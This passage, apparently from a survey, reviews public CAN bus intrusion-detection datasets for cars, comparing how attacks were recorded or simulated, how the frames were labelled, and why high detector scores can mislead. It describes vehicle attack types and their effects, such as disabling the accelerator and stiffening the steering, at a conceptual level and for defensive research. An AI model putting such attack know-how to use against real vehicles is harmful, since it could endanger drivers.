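The pasted frame starts while the genuine one still occupies the bus, which can't happen on a real bus. The pasted frame would have to wait until 10.222 milliseconds, and would then go ahead of 0x2B0 because its ID is lower. 0x2B0 and 0x300 would both start 0.222 milliseconds late, and any frames waiting behind them would also be late until the bus had enough idle time to catch up.

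The simplest correction is to delay every frame after the false one by 0.222 milliseconds. But with 50 false frames a second, these delays add 11.1 milliseconds to every second of traffic, so all the genuine senders seem to have slowed down by 1.1%. In a real car, they wouldn't slow down this way, because they keep to their own clocks.

Deleting frames also leaves false timings. If the researcher removes the genuine 0x1A0 from the original recording, 0x2B0 still starts at 10.222 milliseconds, even though 0x1A0 may have delayed it. Nobody can calculate how much earlier 0x2B0 would have started, because the log records when each frame was sent but not when its sender was ready.

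This doesn't affect a detector that reads only the data bytes, but it can affect one that checks timing. Pollicino and colleagues rebuilt a detector that raises an alarm when the interval between two frames with the same ID differs too much from the usual one. For the Volvo, they set the limit at 4%, which is 0.4 milliseconds for a frame sent every 10 milliseconds, or less than the length of two frames in the example. For a Kia Soul, they set it at 25%, which would not detect errors of this size. Edited data can make such a detector look better than it is, because the detector catches timings that no real attack would produce, or worse, because a real attack would have delayed other frames and left more traces.

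### Removing frames from a real attack

Gazdag and colleagues changed only the data bytes, which avoids the timing problem because every frame keeps its place in the recording. To make its masquerade attacks, the Oak Ridge group instead recorded real fabrication attacks, in which the car received one false frame immediately after each genuine one, and then deleted the genuine frames. The remaining false frames had travelled over the bus in the recorded order, and the researchers had seen the car react to them.

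Verma and colleagues consider this the closest available substitute for a real masquerade attack, and they knew of no public recording of one. In November 2026, *CANMentor* (2026) still used the simulated masquerade attacks in ROAD to test a new detector.

The method has small flaws. Each false frame arrives slightly later than the genuine one would have, leaving a short gap where the genuine frame was. The car also received both frames, and the contradiction between them may have affected it, as it did the Jeep Cherokee. If so, the edited recording would show the car's reaction but not the contradiction that caused it.

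### Why an edited recording cannot show a reaction

When someone adds an attack by editing a recording of normal driving, the recording does not show how the vehicle or driver would have reacted. Suppose the genuine engine speed was 2,000 rpm and the edited frames give 5,000. In a real attack, the transmission might have changed gear or the driver might have braked, and many other signals would have changed as a result. In the edited recording, those signals are unchanged because the ECUs that sent them had received 2,000.

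This can make the attack too easy to detect, since a detector that compares signals will find a larger contradiction than a real attack might have caused. The dataset may also label as an attack a false value that the car would have ignored. Verma and colleagues warn that sending false values for a correctly decoded signal often fails to produce the desired response, or any response.

Gazdag and colleagues partly addressed this problem by checking on their test vehicle that false values for road speed and engine speed had an effect, since the dashboard displays both. This check makes their choice of signals credible, but it does not establish how the rest of the car would have behaved in each edited drive.

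### Why researchers publish so little realistic data

Verma and colleagues list three obstacles to publishing realistic data. One is the skill and effort that attacks require. Free software and the diagnostic port make it easy to read a car's CAN traffic and send arbitrary frames, but silencing a genuine sender is much harder, and causing a chosen effect requires decoding the right signals first. The Oak Ridge group, who say they are not professionals in offensive security, repeatedly knocked their own attacking device off the bus by accident, because CAN shuts out a device that causes too many errors.

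Realistic attack data is also dangerous to collect. When the Oak Ridge group sent four contradictory wheel speeds, the accelerator stopped working, and in some cases the car needed a restart. This is harmless on a dynamometer but could kill someone on a motorway. An attack can also disable an ECU permanently. Dynamometers and closed tracks protect people, but most researchers have no access to them.

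The remaining obstacle is secrecy and the legal risk it brings. Manufacturers regard their signal encodings as intellectual property and may sue over a careless release of attack data. Researchers who discover a new vulnerability may also have to inform the manufacturer first, which delays publication. The Oak Ridge group found a vulnerability that made the car accelerate to a fixed speed and stay there, whatever the driver did with the accelerator pedal. The group reported it and published recordings of the car in this state, but not of the traffic that had caused it.

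Drivers also have reason to want this data kept private. Lestyán, Acs and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Vehicle Sensor Signals from CAN Logs for Driver Re-identification*, used signals from CAN logs to recognise individuals among 33 drivers. They conclude that a log can be personal data even if its publisher does not reveal where the signals are in it.

These obstacles make realistic data expensive, but *CAN-MIRGU* shows that researchers can overcome them for injection attacks, even in a moving car.

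### What anonymising the data removes

The Oak Ridge group found a vulnerability and thought it irresponsible to reveal the make and model of the car, so it altered the data to disguise the car. It shifted all the timestamps by the same amount, which did no harm because the intervals stayed the same. The other changes removed information that some detectors need.

The group gave every ID a new number without preserving the order. Users therefore cannot tell which of two waiting frames had priority, and a detector cannot check whether a delay makes sense. Users also cannot add false frames to ROAD with correct timing, because the calculation in the example above depends on the original IDs.

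The group also deleted all diagnostic messages, so ROAD cannot be used to test whether a detector recognises attacks that use them. It replaced messages that were constant, irregular or rarer than one every ten seconds with identical filler messages, which preserve the timing of the originals but not their IDs or contents. It also rearranged the data within each ID in a consistent way, so detectors can still learn how the signals change together, but someone with the manufacturer's decoding rules could not apply them directly.

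Anonymised frames may still be recognisable. Buscemi and colleagues assumed that a manufacturer had changed the frame IDs in a new car, and trained a model to match its frames to known ones from other cars of the same industrial group. The model used each frame's priority, data length, average sending frequency and variation in that frequency, as well as the share of its bits that ever changed and how often they changed. For known frames whose data changed during the recording, the model was about 80% accurate on those with fewer than eight bytes of data and 58% accurate on those with eight.

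The method might do worse on ROAD, where the new IDs hide the priority and the group padded all shorter data to eight bytes with zeros. ROAD keeps most of the other clues because detectors also need them.

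## What do the first public CAN attack datasets contain, and are they still fit for use?

Between 2017 and 2019, three groups published five datasets of CAN attacks. The Hacking and Countermeasures Research Lab (HCRL) in South Korea made OTIDS, Survival Analysis and Car-Hacking. Bosch made SynCAN, and the Eindhoven group made the dataset with edited recordings. Verma and colleagues examined all five, and the durations below come from their work.

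| Dataset | Source of the traffic | Total length | Attacks | How the makers produced them | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS (2017) | Kia Soul | 1 h 8 min | Flood, random frames, "impersonation" | False frames sent into the car | Rough start times only |
| Survival Analysis (2018) | Hyundai Sonata, Kia Soul, Chevrolet Spark | 12 min | Flood, random frames, "malfunction" | False frames sent into the cars | Every frame |
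| Car-Hacking (2018) | Hyundai Sonata | 7 h 38 min, or about 2 h 30 min after trimming | Flood, random frames, false gear, false engine speed | False frames sent into the car | Every frame |
| SynCAN (2019) | Simulation | 24 h 45 min | Constant, drifting or replayed signal, missing frames, flood | Simulation | Every message, but by time interval |
| Eindhoven v2 (2019) | Opel Astra, Renault Clio, laboratory bench | 1 h 43 min | Diagnostic, random frames, replay, suspension, flood | Edited recordings, plus one real attack on the bench | Free text |

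A flood, or denial-of-service (DoS) attack, usually consists of frames with the ID 0x000, which have priority over all genuine frames. A fuzzing attack consists of random frames.

### OTIDS and its missing labels

HCRL recorded OTIDS to test one detector, which sends a remote frame (a request for the data of a certain ID) and measures how quickly the responsible ECU answers. According to *CAN Dataset for intrusion detection (OTIDS)*, the lab's own description, the response time is steady in a healthy network and changes during an attack.

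The OTIDS recordings contain requests and answers that cars don't normally send. The requests are marked and easy to delete, but Verma and colleagues found the answers harder to identify. The extra traffic also slightly shifts the timing of other frames, so a timing detector trained on OTIDS may learn patterns that don't occur in an ordinary car.

Labeling is a bigger problem, because OTIDS has no record of which frames are false. HCRL indicated that the fuzzing and impersonation attacks start about 250 seconds into the recordings, but Verma and colleagues found that they run throughout. HCRL's own paper also shows a false frame 0.16 seconds into the fuzzing recording.

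Suppose a research group trusts the 250 seconds and trains a detector on the first part of the fuzzing recording as normal traffic. The detector learns that random frames are normal and later misses them. If the group uses the same stretch for testing, correct alarms count as false ones. Either way, a good detector looks bad. (Only the flood is easy to label afterwards, because every frame with the ID 0x000 is false.)

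HCRL presented its "impersonation" attack as a masquerade attack, but Verma and colleagues saw no sign that the genuine sender ever stopped transmitting. The only false frames seem to be answers to the remote frames. A detector that counts frames might flag these extra answers, and its makers could then wrongly conclude that it catches masquerade attacks.

Verma and colleagues advise against using OTIDS for any detector that doesn't use remote frames. Unlike the other fuzzing attacks in their survey, the one in OTIDS uses only IDs that occur in the car's normal traffic, so a detector can't catch it just by looking for unknown IDs. However, the dataset has no labels, which makes it hard to calculate a detector's score.

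### Survival Analysis: three cars but very little normal driving

The next dataset labels each frame as normal or injected. To build it, Han, Kwak and Kim (2018), in *Anomaly intrusion detection method for vehicular networks based on survival analysis*, attacked three cars in the same three ways, for five seconds out of every 20. In the "malfunction" attack, they chose one ID per car and sent frames with that ID and zeros or random values as data. The cars reacted abnormally, but nobody outside the lab knows what the chosen IDs control.

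The dataset's main strength is that it covers three cars. One car's bus may carry much more traffic than another's, so a time limit that works in the Sonata may fail in the Spark. Verma and colleagues recommend the dataset for simple timing detectors meant to work in any car.

The dataset contains only 60 to 90 seconds of normal data per car. An ID that appears once every ten seconds occurs at most nine or ten times in such a recording, and the driver has little time to do anything unusual, so a detector trained on this data learns only a narrow range of normal behaviour.

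So little data is also almost useless for measuring false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, a detector that averages one every 30 seconds, too many for a driver to tolerate, still has a 5% chance of producing none in 90 seconds. Using all 90 seconds for testing would also leave none for training.

The shortage affects current work. In *Deep Defence on Wheels*, Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026) trained a neural network on part of the normal recordings to recognise usual sequences of IDs, and used a separate part to set the alarm threshold. For the Sonata, this separate part consisted of 150 blocks of 100 frames, or about 7.5 seconds of traffic at 2,000 frames a second. They chose the lowest threshold at which none of the 150 blocks caused an alarm, and acknowledge that this does not independently test the false-alarm rate.

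The attack recordings also contain normal frames, but each recording lasts only 25 to 100 seconds. The attacks are easy to detect because the false frames arrive so fast that they disrupt message timing across the whole bus.

### SynCAN: signals without frames

SynCAN has plenty of normal data because a program generated it. It has ten IDs with a total of 20 signals. *SynCAN Dataset*, the description published by the Bosch subsidiary ETAS, specifies which files are for training and which are for testing, and detectors are supposed to train on normal data only. This makes SynCAN the closest of the five datasets to a benchmark.

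It also has the subtlest attacks of the five. In one, a signal drifts slowly away from its true value. In another, the attacker replaces a signal's values with earlier values of the same signal. A detector that only checks whether a value is possible would miss the replay, because every value in it occurred in normal traffic. Each attack file contains about a hundred attacks lasting two to four seconds.

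SynCAN has no raw frames, so it can only test detectors that read signals. It gives them an advantage by supplying the signals already decoded. In a real car, the detector's developers would need the manufacturer's DBC file or a reliable way to reconstruct it, and decoding errors could cause false alarms that never occur in SynCAN. The artificial signals are also cleaner than real ones, so a detector can use a tighter threshold than it could in a car.

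Users should score SynCAN by time interval rather than by single message because, according to ETAS, the labels of all IDs are set to 1 during an attack, including those that the attacker leaves alone. Suppose all ten IDs appear equally often and the attack falsifies one of them. A detector that flagged only the false messages would then have a recall of 10%, while one that flagged every message during the attack would have 100%. Labelling by time makes more sense for the attack that suppresses messages, because a missing message can't carry a label.

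Verma and colleagues criticised SynCAN for having no separate normal data for measuring false alarms. However, ETAS's description of the dataset lists a test file of only normal data, so either Bosch added the file later or Verma and colleagues overlooked it. Nobody is likely to correct other problems, because ETAS archived the dataset in July 2023.

### The Eindhoven dataset: useful for missing frames

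*Automotive Controller Area Network (CAN) Bus Intrusion Dataset v2* (Dupont, Lekidis and colleagues, 2019) contains normal recordings and attacks for two cars and a test bench. The bench consists of a Volkswagen instrument cluster, two small programmable boards and a joystick in place of the accelerator pedal. Dupont and colleagues carried out only one attack on a bus, using one of the bench's boards to send false frames, and made the others by editing recordings.

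The fabrication attacks were made by inserting frames and adjusting the timestamps by hand, so a timing detector can perform better or worse on them than on real attacks.

Dupont and colleagues created the flood by overwriting about ten seconds of existing frames instead of adding new ones, so the number of frames per second hardly changes. A detector that measures bus load would probably miss this flood even if it could detect a real one, while one that checks for each expected ID would detect it too easily because the genuine frames disappear completely.

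The labels are in an unstructured text file, so a program can't read them directly. Each group has to convert them by hand, and two groups may end up with different labels for the same recording.

Even so, the dataset contains two kinds of attack that the other four lack. Verma and colleagues found no other public attack that uses the diagnostic protocol, and no other suspension attack in traffic from a real car. Deleting frames imitates a suspended sender fairly well if the detector only checks whether expected frames arrive. It works less well for a detector that relies on the reactions of other ECUs, which editing can't reproduce.

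### Car-Hacking: 1,200 attacks on a car that was standing still

Car-Hacking is the largest of the datasets with real attacks. According to HCRL's *car hacking dataset*, each of its four attack recordings contains 300 attacks of a single type, each lasting three to five seconds. Every frame has a label. The dataset also includes about 500 seconds of normal driving. Counts in *CANMentor* add up to 16.6 million frames in the four attack recordings, of which 2.3 million are false.

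These counts don't fit HCRL's description. The lab says it sent a false frame every 0.3 milliseconds during the floods. At that rate, an attack of at least three seconds should contain at least 10,000 false frames. The recording has 587,521 frames labelled as false for 300 attacks, an average of fewer than 2,000 per attack. The attacks must have been shorter or slower than stated, unless many false frames are mislabelled. The data are still usable, but researchers should measure the attack rate themselves instead of copying it from the description.

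Verma and colleagues found a more serious defect near the end of each attack recording. Soon after the last attack, the bus carries no messages for 22 seconds in the flood recording and for around 3,000 seconds in the other three. They suspect the bus went into standby because nobody was using the car. HCRL doesn't mention the gaps.

A gap like this can ruin a timing detector's training. Many detectors rescale the intervals between frames by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. In a recording of four million frames, a single gap of 3,000 seconds raises the standard deviation to about 1.5 seconds. If an attack shortens the usual interval from 0.5 to 0.3 milliseconds, the difference after rescaling is about one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation, which has almost no effect on a neural network's output. The gap can also cause an apparent false alarm, because a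 detector of suspension attacks would correctly report that all the frames have disappeared.

Cutting off each recording just before the gap solves this problem. Verma and colleagues give the exact times for these cuts, which remove more than half of the total length in the table and leave about two hours and 25 minutes of attack recordings.

Trimming cannot fix the mismatch between the normal driving and the attacks on a standing car. A detector trained only on the driving data may raise alarms between the attacks because the car is standing still, and these false alarms lower its score. But if researchers take normal examples from the driving data and anomalous ones from the attack recordings, a detector can score well by learning to tell a moving car from a stationary one, without learning anything about attacks. Taking normal and false frames from the same recordings removes this shortcut,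 although the data still contains no attacks on a moving car.

Verma and colleagues conclude that Car-Hacking is a poor choice even for testing a simple detector. This seems right for detectors trained only on the normal driving, but a little harsh for those that learn from labelled frames within the attack recordings, because these recordings are at least consistent with each other.

### What a score of 100% is worth

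Researchers have mostly ignored this advice. The review by Solaas and colleagues lists 15 papers that used Car-Hacking, compared with six for OTIDS and four for SynCAN. Several of them report perfect results:

| Attack | Methods with 100% precision, recall, accuracy and F1 |
|---|---|
| Flood | A neural network with memory (LSTM), a statistical method, a nearest-neighbour method |
| Random frames | The same statistical method |
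| False engine speed | The same LSTM |
| False gear | The same LSTM |

The review is not entirely reliable on details. Its discussion gives the LSTM a score of 100% on random frames, but its table does not. The review also lists 100% accuracy on false engine speed and gear under OTIDS, which has no such recordings. These results probably belong to Car-Hacking. The two datasets are easy to confuse because the web addresses Verma and colleagues give for them differ by one letter.

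But there is little doubt about the near-perfect scores in general. A statistical method, a comparison with the nearest known examples and a neural network all achieve them, which suggests that the floods are easy to detect. HCRL gave all the false frames in this recording the ID 0x000, which genuine ECUs don't normally use, so a single rule that flags this ID should find every one of them without any learning.

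The false engine speeds are only slightly harder to detect. That recording has about 2,200 false frames per attack, so even if the attack lasts five seconds, more than 400 arrive each second. If the genuine frames with the same ID arrive 50 times a second, as in the invented example of 0x1A0, the total rises at least ninefold, which a frame counter would detect.

Khandelwal and Shreejith show that a detector doesn't even need to count frames. One of their detectors classifies each frame using only its ID and data. It keeps no record of earlier frames, so it can't use how often an ID appears or what the engine speed was a moment ago. It still classifies over 99.9% of the frames correctly on both Car-Hacking and Survival Analysis.

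The false gear and engine speed frames have the same IDs as the genuine ones, so a detector must tell them apart by the data bytes alone. The standing car probably makes this easier, since its gear and engine speed would vary much less than on the road. A false value that is common in normal driving could look suspicious only because the genuine frames in the recording never contain it, and the same detector might miss it in a moving car.

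Repeated frames may raise the score further. Khandelwal and Shreejith took about 10 million training frames and 620,200 test frames from the same four types of attack. If an attack sends the same false frame thousands of times, many test frames will be identical to training frames, and a detector can classify them correctly just by memorizing the training data.

A score of 100% on this dataset can be valid, but researchers can no longer use the dataset to tell which of two good detectors is better. Scores of 99.95% and 99.99% on such crude attacks don't indicate how either detector would handle a masquerade attack.

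Learned detectors can still fail on Car-Hacking if their training data are poor. *CANMentor* gave five simulated vehicles training sets with different proportions of each attack. Two of the detectors reached an accuracy above 99.8%, but another recognised only 12.6% of the floods, which the simple rule for the ID 0x000 should catch completely. After the system used a large language model as a teacher, the weak detector's recall on floods rose to over 98%. In this experiment, testing on Car-Hacking separated well-trained detectors from poorly trained ones, even though the dataset can't be used to rank the best detectors.

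### Why researchers keep using it

*CANMentor* and *Deep Defence on Wheels*, both from 2026, still use the HCRL dataset eight years after its release, and there are good reasons for this. HCRL provides the data free for academic use, in simple tables with a label in every row. Few other datasets have so many attacks on a real car. The many repetitions help with training and reduce the influence of chance on the score.

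Car-Hacking also suits experiments in which the subtlety of the attack doesn't matter. Khandelwal and Shreejith wanted to run their detector on a small, energy-saving chip. The detector takes 0.25 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for 2,000 frames a second, and would take just as long if the attacks were harder to detect. But they also simplified the detector's arithmetic to save energy, and its accuracy of over 99.9% on Car-Hacking can't show whether this made it worse at catching subtle attacks.

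The most common argument for using the dataset is that a group can compare its results with those of many earlier papers. Such comparisons are limited because HCRL published separate recordings for each attack but did not specify which parts are for training and which for testing. Khandelwal and Shreejith score single frames and use about 5% of their data for testing. *CANMentor* scores windows of 64 frames and divides the data roughly equally between training, testing and a simulation of later use. Both report accuracies above 99.9%, but these figures measure different things. A new group would have to rerun the older detectors on its own split to make a fair comparison.

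Car-Hacking is still useful as a first check, which the group can run in an afternoon. A detector that fails on these attacks almost certainly has a fault in its design or training. Passing is much weaker evidence that a detector works, especially if it is meant to catch stealthy attacks, because none of the 1,200 attacks is a masquerade. In *ATHENA*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used ROAD to test their detector, which looks for false data in frames with normal timing. They considered ROAD the first high-quality data on masquerade attacks.

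## What did the later CAN datasets improve?

The first public CAN datasets mostly contain crude attacks, often on a stationary car, and some have very little normal driving. Since 2020, several groups have published datasets that fix one or more of these problems. None fixes them all, so the right choice still depends on what the detector is meant to do.

### Attacks that hardly disturb the timing

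A frame counter can detect most of the older attacks because the false frames arrive so fast. The Oak Ridge group made the targeted attacks in ROAD much harder to notice. They sent exactly one false frame after each genuine frame with the target ID, and in most of the attacks the false frame differs from the genuine one only in the bits of a single signal. Verma and colleagues argue that no fabrication attack can be stealthier, because with fewer false frames the car would return to the genuine value.

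ROAD contains 33 attack recordings and 12 of normal driving, all from one car built in the mid-2010s. The attack recordings break down as follows:

| Attack | Effect on the car | Fabrication recordings | Masquerade versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four contradictory wheel speeds | Accelerator stops working | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum speed | Speedometer shows its maximum | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum coolant temperature | Warning light comes on | 1 | 1 |
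| Reverse light falsely on or off | Lights don't match the gear | 6 | 6 |
| Random frames | Varied | 3 | – |

The remaining four recordings show the car after the group exploited the accelerator vulnerability. They contain no false frames. The car's own ECUs send every message at the normal rate, but the speed no longer matches the pedal position. In the CAN data, this would look much like a fault.

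A hypothetical recording of frame 0x1A0 shows how a fabrication attack differs from its masquerade version. The genuine sender reports 2,000 rpm every 20 milliseconds, and the attacker starts reporting 5,000 rpm shortly after the second frame.

| Time (ms) | Sender | Engine speed (rpm) | Fabrication recording | Masquerade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Genuine | 2,000 | Present | Present |
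| 20.0 | Genuine | 2,000 | Present | Deleted |
| 20.3 | Attacker | 5,000 | Present | Present |
| 40.0 | Genuine | 2,000 | Present | Deleted |
| 40.3 | Attacker | 5,000 | Present | Present |

In the fabrication recording, the gaps between frames alternate between 0.3 and 19.7 milliseconds during the attack. A plot of the engine speed shows two lines, one that continues at 2,000 rpm and another at 5,000. In the masquerade version, the plot shows a single line that jumps from 2,000 to 5,000 rpm. The first gap is 20.3 milliseconds and the next is 20 again, so a timing detector would have to notice one gap that is 1.5% too long.

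The masquerades also differ in how much they disturb the data. False wheel speeds jump and contradict each other. The false speedometer value jumps, but the other signals in the frame stay the same. The reverse light signal is a single bit that also changes in normal driving, so a detector can only recognize a false value by comparing it with the gear. Verma and colleagues expect detectors that model each signal separately to catch the masquerades, but this seems doubtful for the reverse light.

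Simple rules are therefore much less useful on ROAD. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant, 2026) reports that looking for an unknown ID, a dominant ID or a constant byte gives an F1 above 0.99 on every attack in Car-Hacking. It describes such rules as ineffective on ROAD because the attacks there reuse genuine IDs. The targeted attacks do, but some of the random frames have IDs that never occur in normal traffic.

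ROAD's main weakness is its narrow range. The attacks target only three of the car's 106 IDs, according to Rajapaksha and colleagues, and the masquerade recordings average about 50 seconds. The timestamps are accurate to only 0.1 milliseconds, which is too coarse for some timing detectors. The abstract lists over 3.5 hours of data, but the recordings in the table total 3 hours and 27 minutes, including 11 minutes of masquerade recordings that are edited copies.

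### Does ROAD have labels?

Published descriptions disagree on whether ROAD is labelled. Lampe and Meng (2023), in *can-train-and-test*, call it unlabelled, as do Rajapaksha and colleagues. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) describes every frame as labelled with the help of metadata.

ROAD comes as raw logs and as a decoded version. The raw logs don't label each row and come only with the attack intervals and a description of the false frames. The decoded version lists signal values instead of raw bytes and labels each row 0 for normal or 1 for attack. It covers the 12 normal recordings, the 13 masquerades and the four accelerator recordings. It leaves out the other attacks because a detector can catch them without reading the data in the frames.

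The decoded signals have no names or physical units because the group extracted them with an automatic method. A detector can learn that two signals usually rise together, but not that one is road speed and the other engine speed.

Users of the raw logs have to make their own frame labels, and can easily get them wrong. Hegde and colleagues match frames by attack interval and ID. This works for a masquerade, where every frame with the target ID is false during the attack. In a fabrication recording, half of those frames are genuine, so a user who ignores the data bytes would label twice as many frames as false. (The mistake would hardly affect Hegde and colleagues, who classify windows and count a window as an attack if it contains any false frame.)

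Sources also differ on the accelerator recordings. *CANMentor* excludes them, stating that their labels are not public, but according to Verma and colleagues, the attack interval runs from the beginning to the end of each recording. These recordings can therefore test whether a detector raises an alarm, but not whether it does so at the right moment. Scoring individual frames makes little sense because a genuine ECU sent them all.

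### More normal driving

ROAD's three hours of normal driving are a large improvement on the 60 to 90 seconds per car in Survival Analysis. The drivers also did unusual things, such as opening a door while the car was moving. Like the attacks, ten of the 12 normal recordings were made on the dynamometer.

Three hours is still short for measuring false alarms. By the calculation used above for Survival Analysis, a detector that averages one false alarm an hour has a 5% chance of producing none in three hours.

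CAN-MIRGU has 17 hours of normal driving, recorded on British public roads over six weeks. Even if a group tested a detector on all of it and saw no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about one every six hours, by the same calculation.

Lampe and Meng's can-train-and-test dataset has 91.8 million normal frames from six drivers, or roughly 13 hours at 2,000 frames a second. One of its four vehicles accounts for 58% of these frames. Some recordings show the vehicle with its electronics on but its engine off, when many ECUs send no frames. A detector trained only on driving might report the missing frames as an attack.

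The CrySyS dataset from Budapest has 26 normal recordings totalling more than 2.5 hours, according to Gazdag and colleagues. The recordings cover city streets, country roads and motorways. Koltai and colleagues, from the same laboratory, explain that the attacks replace the road speed or engine speed with a constant, replay earlier values or add an offset. Some attacks falsify both signals at once, which makes them harder to detect if the two false values are consistent with each other.

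Some descriptions of CrySyS are out of date. *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data*, the published version of the ROAD paper, describes it as a set of normal recordings with a tool for adding attacks, but no recorded attacks. That description refers to an earlier release. *Investigation of Security Threat Datasets for Intra- and Inter-Vehicular Environments* reports that this release contained seven short recordings and one long one. The 2023 release includes ready-made attacks.

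The tool lets other groups make further masquerades by replacing bytes or adding to them, but Verma and colleagues found that the version they examined could only change whole bytes, all in the same way. This causes problems for signals longer than one byte. For example, an engine speed of 2,000 rpm might be stored as 1F 40, in steps of 0.25 rpm. Adding 1 to both bytes gives 20 41, or about 2,064 rpm, so the speed can only drift in jumps of about 64 rpm. Changing only the second byte allows finer steps, but the speed can't rise above 2,048 rpm unless the first byte changes too.

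Attacks are not predefined if each group generates its own, even if every group uses the same tool. To get comparable results, a group has to use the finished attacks or publish its own.

### Cars and attacks that the detector has not seen

A detector may work only on the car and the attacks in its training data. Researchers can check this with can-train-and-test, because Lampe and Meng recorded equivalent attacks on a 2011 Chevrolet Impala, a 2011 Chevrolet Traverse, a 2016 Chevrolet Silverado and a 2017 Subaru Forester.

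They list nine types of attack, including floods, random frames, false speeds, false engine speeds, false gears, and combinations of two or three false signals. In the "systematic" attack, the false frames run through all possible IDs in order. The "interval" attack adds one or more false frames after each genuine one, much like the targeted attacks in ROAD. In the "standstill" attack, the engine revs but the vehicle doesn't accelerate. Some false speeds are obvious, such as 60 mph in a car travelling at 10 mph, while others are only one or two mph too high.

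The final dataset has 193 million frames, divided into four similar parts. Each part has one training set and four test sets:

| | Attacks from the training set | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle from the training set | Test 1 | Test 3 |
| New vehicle | Test 2 | Test 4 |

Researchers can use these tests to find out why a detector fails. If it does well on tests 1 and 3 but badly on test 2, for example, it can handle new attacks but not a new car.

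The tests with a new vehicle are very demanding. Even the Impala and the Silverado, from the same manufacturer, share only some of their IDs, and frames with shared IDs often have longer data fields in the Silverado. A detector that treats every unknown ID as an attack would raise constant false alarms on a new vehicle. This problem matters for a device that owners can plug into any car, but less for a manufacturer that can train a separate detector for each model.

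Attacks are also rarer in some tests than in others. In the first of the four parts, Lampe and Meng's results imply that false frames make up about 2.5% of test 2 but 0.1% of test 4. A detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate on both would have lower precision, and so a lower F1, on test 4. A difference in F1 between the two tests therefore may not be caused by the new attacks.

The floods and random-frame attacks also have a timing problem, because Lampe and Meng made them by replaying normal recordings and adding false frames during the replay. They acknowledge that replaying changed the intervals between genuine frames. A timing detector trained on the original recordings might therefore react to the replay instead of the attack. Many of the attacks with false signal values avoid this problem because Lampe and Meng carried them out in moving vehicles.

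Every frame in can-train-and-test has a label, but the dataset contains no masquerade attacks in which the genuine sender stops transmitting. Lampe and Meng plan to add them but see drawbacks in both ways of making them. Deleting the genuine frames after recording would make the data less realistic, and silencing an ECU in a real car could leave it permanently unusable.

Not all studies use the harder tests. *Multi-Stage Knowledge-Distilled VGAE and GAT for Robust Controller-Area-Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports results only for known vehicles and known attacks. These results can't show whether its detector would work in another car, although the dataset can be used to test this.

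### Attacks on a moving car

CAN-MIRGU is valuable because it describes the car's reaction to each attack and has far more normal data from a single car. Rajapaksha and colleagues present it as the first public dataset to include attacks with verified effects on a moving vehicle. This claim seems wrong, because Lampe and Meng had already published attacks with known physical effects that they carried out while driving on rural roads.

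The car is a 2016 electric model with automated-driving functions. For safety, the group switched these functions off and limited the speed to 30 mph on a closed proving ground, so the data can't show how an automated driving system reacts to false signals or what the same attacks would do on a motorway.

The attacks were recorded on a proving ground and the normal driving on public roads, so a detector might learn to distinguish the two settings instead of detecting attacks. Users can check for this because the group also recorded normal CAN traffic before and after each attack. If the detector raises alarms on that traffic too, it is probably reacting to the setting.

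CAN-MIRGU contains 26 real attacks and ten simulated ones, lasting almost three hours in total. They cover 13 of the car's 56 IDs, from the most frequent to the rarest, compared with three IDs in ROAD. In one attack, the false frames have IDs picked at random from the car's normal traffic and data bytes set to their maximum. OTIDS had a similar attack but no usable labels, whereas CAN-MIRGU labels every frame.

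The five simulated suspension attacks are an exception because, as in SynCAN, their labels mark every frame during the attack as anomalous, including frames from unaffected ECUs. Users should therefore score these attacks by time interval.

Some of the attacks had serious effects. False values in a frame related to the gears made the steering very stiff, and a slight change to the same frame made the steering too loose. Another attack made the speedometer show 159 mph when the car was travelling at 30 mph.

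Rajapaksha and colleagues say they verified the physical effects of all the injection attacks, but they also report that the car didn't visibly react to the flood or the three replay attacks. In another case, the dashboard showed the wipers were on, but they didn't move. A detector should still find these false frames, but a test of whether it catches dangerous attacks should leave them out.

The flood may have been too weak to affect the car. The paper gives the flood's rate as one false frame per millisecond in the text, but one every 20 milliseconds in a table. At 0.222 milliseconds per frame, as in the earlier timing example, the false frames would occupy about 22% of the bus time at the first rate and 1% at the second, so neither rate would block the bus on its own. Rajapaksha and colleagues suggest instead that the car didn't recognise the ID or rejected the frames because of a wrong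 checksum. Anyone who uses this recording should measure the rate first.

Similar attacks also have different effects on different cars. Contradictory wheel speeds disabled the accelerator in the car used for ROAD, but false wheel speeds in the CAN-MIRGU car only changed the speedometer reading.

A few recordings are unusually long, including a replay attack of almost 18 minutes. Rajapaksha and colleagues intend them for detectors that keep learning from new traffic, because an attacker could gradually train such a detector to classify false data as normal. None of the older datasets has attacks designed for such detectors.

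The five masquerade attacks in CAN-MIRGU are simulated by deleting the genuine frames, as in ROAD. Rajapaksha and colleagues note that a real masquerade would also include the traffic the attacker uses to silence the genuine sender. This traffic might help a detector identify the attack, so the simulated versions could be harder to detect than real ones.

### New recordings with old weaknesses

CICIoV2024 uses a newer car, a 2019 Ford with all its ECUs in place. The University of New Brunswick carried out five flood and spoofing attacks on it (spoofing here means sending false values for a chosen signal). The dataset repeats a known problem, though, because the car couldn't move and many of its signals would have changed much less than on the road.

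CICIoV2024 also appears to have no timestamps, so a detector can't measure the gaps between frames. The university lists only the ID, eight data bytes and three label columns for each frame. It also confirms that many rows are identical, so a detector may score well by memorising them, as in Car-Hacking. The dataset is therefore best suited to detectors that judge each frame by its ID and data, if users remove the duplicates.

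DAGA contains traffic from a 2016 Volvo V40 in several driving situations, with floods, random frames and three kinds of replay. According to Koltai and colleagues, the replays contain frames with a single ID, a sequence in its original order or a sequence in arbitrary order. This makes DAGA useful for detectors that learn which IDs usually follow each other. A sequence in its original order should look normal to such a detector except where it begins and ends, while an arbitrary order should be easier to detect. But DAGA has no masquerade attacks, so a good result on it doesn't show that a detector can recognise false data sent with normal timing.

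HCRL, the laboratory behind Car-Hacking, released another dataset for a competition in 2021. It contains floods, random frames, replays and spoofing on a Hyundai Avante. One label marks each frame as normal or attack, and another gives the type of attack. Lampe and Meng note that the car was generally stationary during the attacks, and the dataset lasts only 23 minutes.

| Dataset | Vehicle | Motion during attacks | Attack types | Labels | Main weaknesses |
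|---|---|---|---|---|---|
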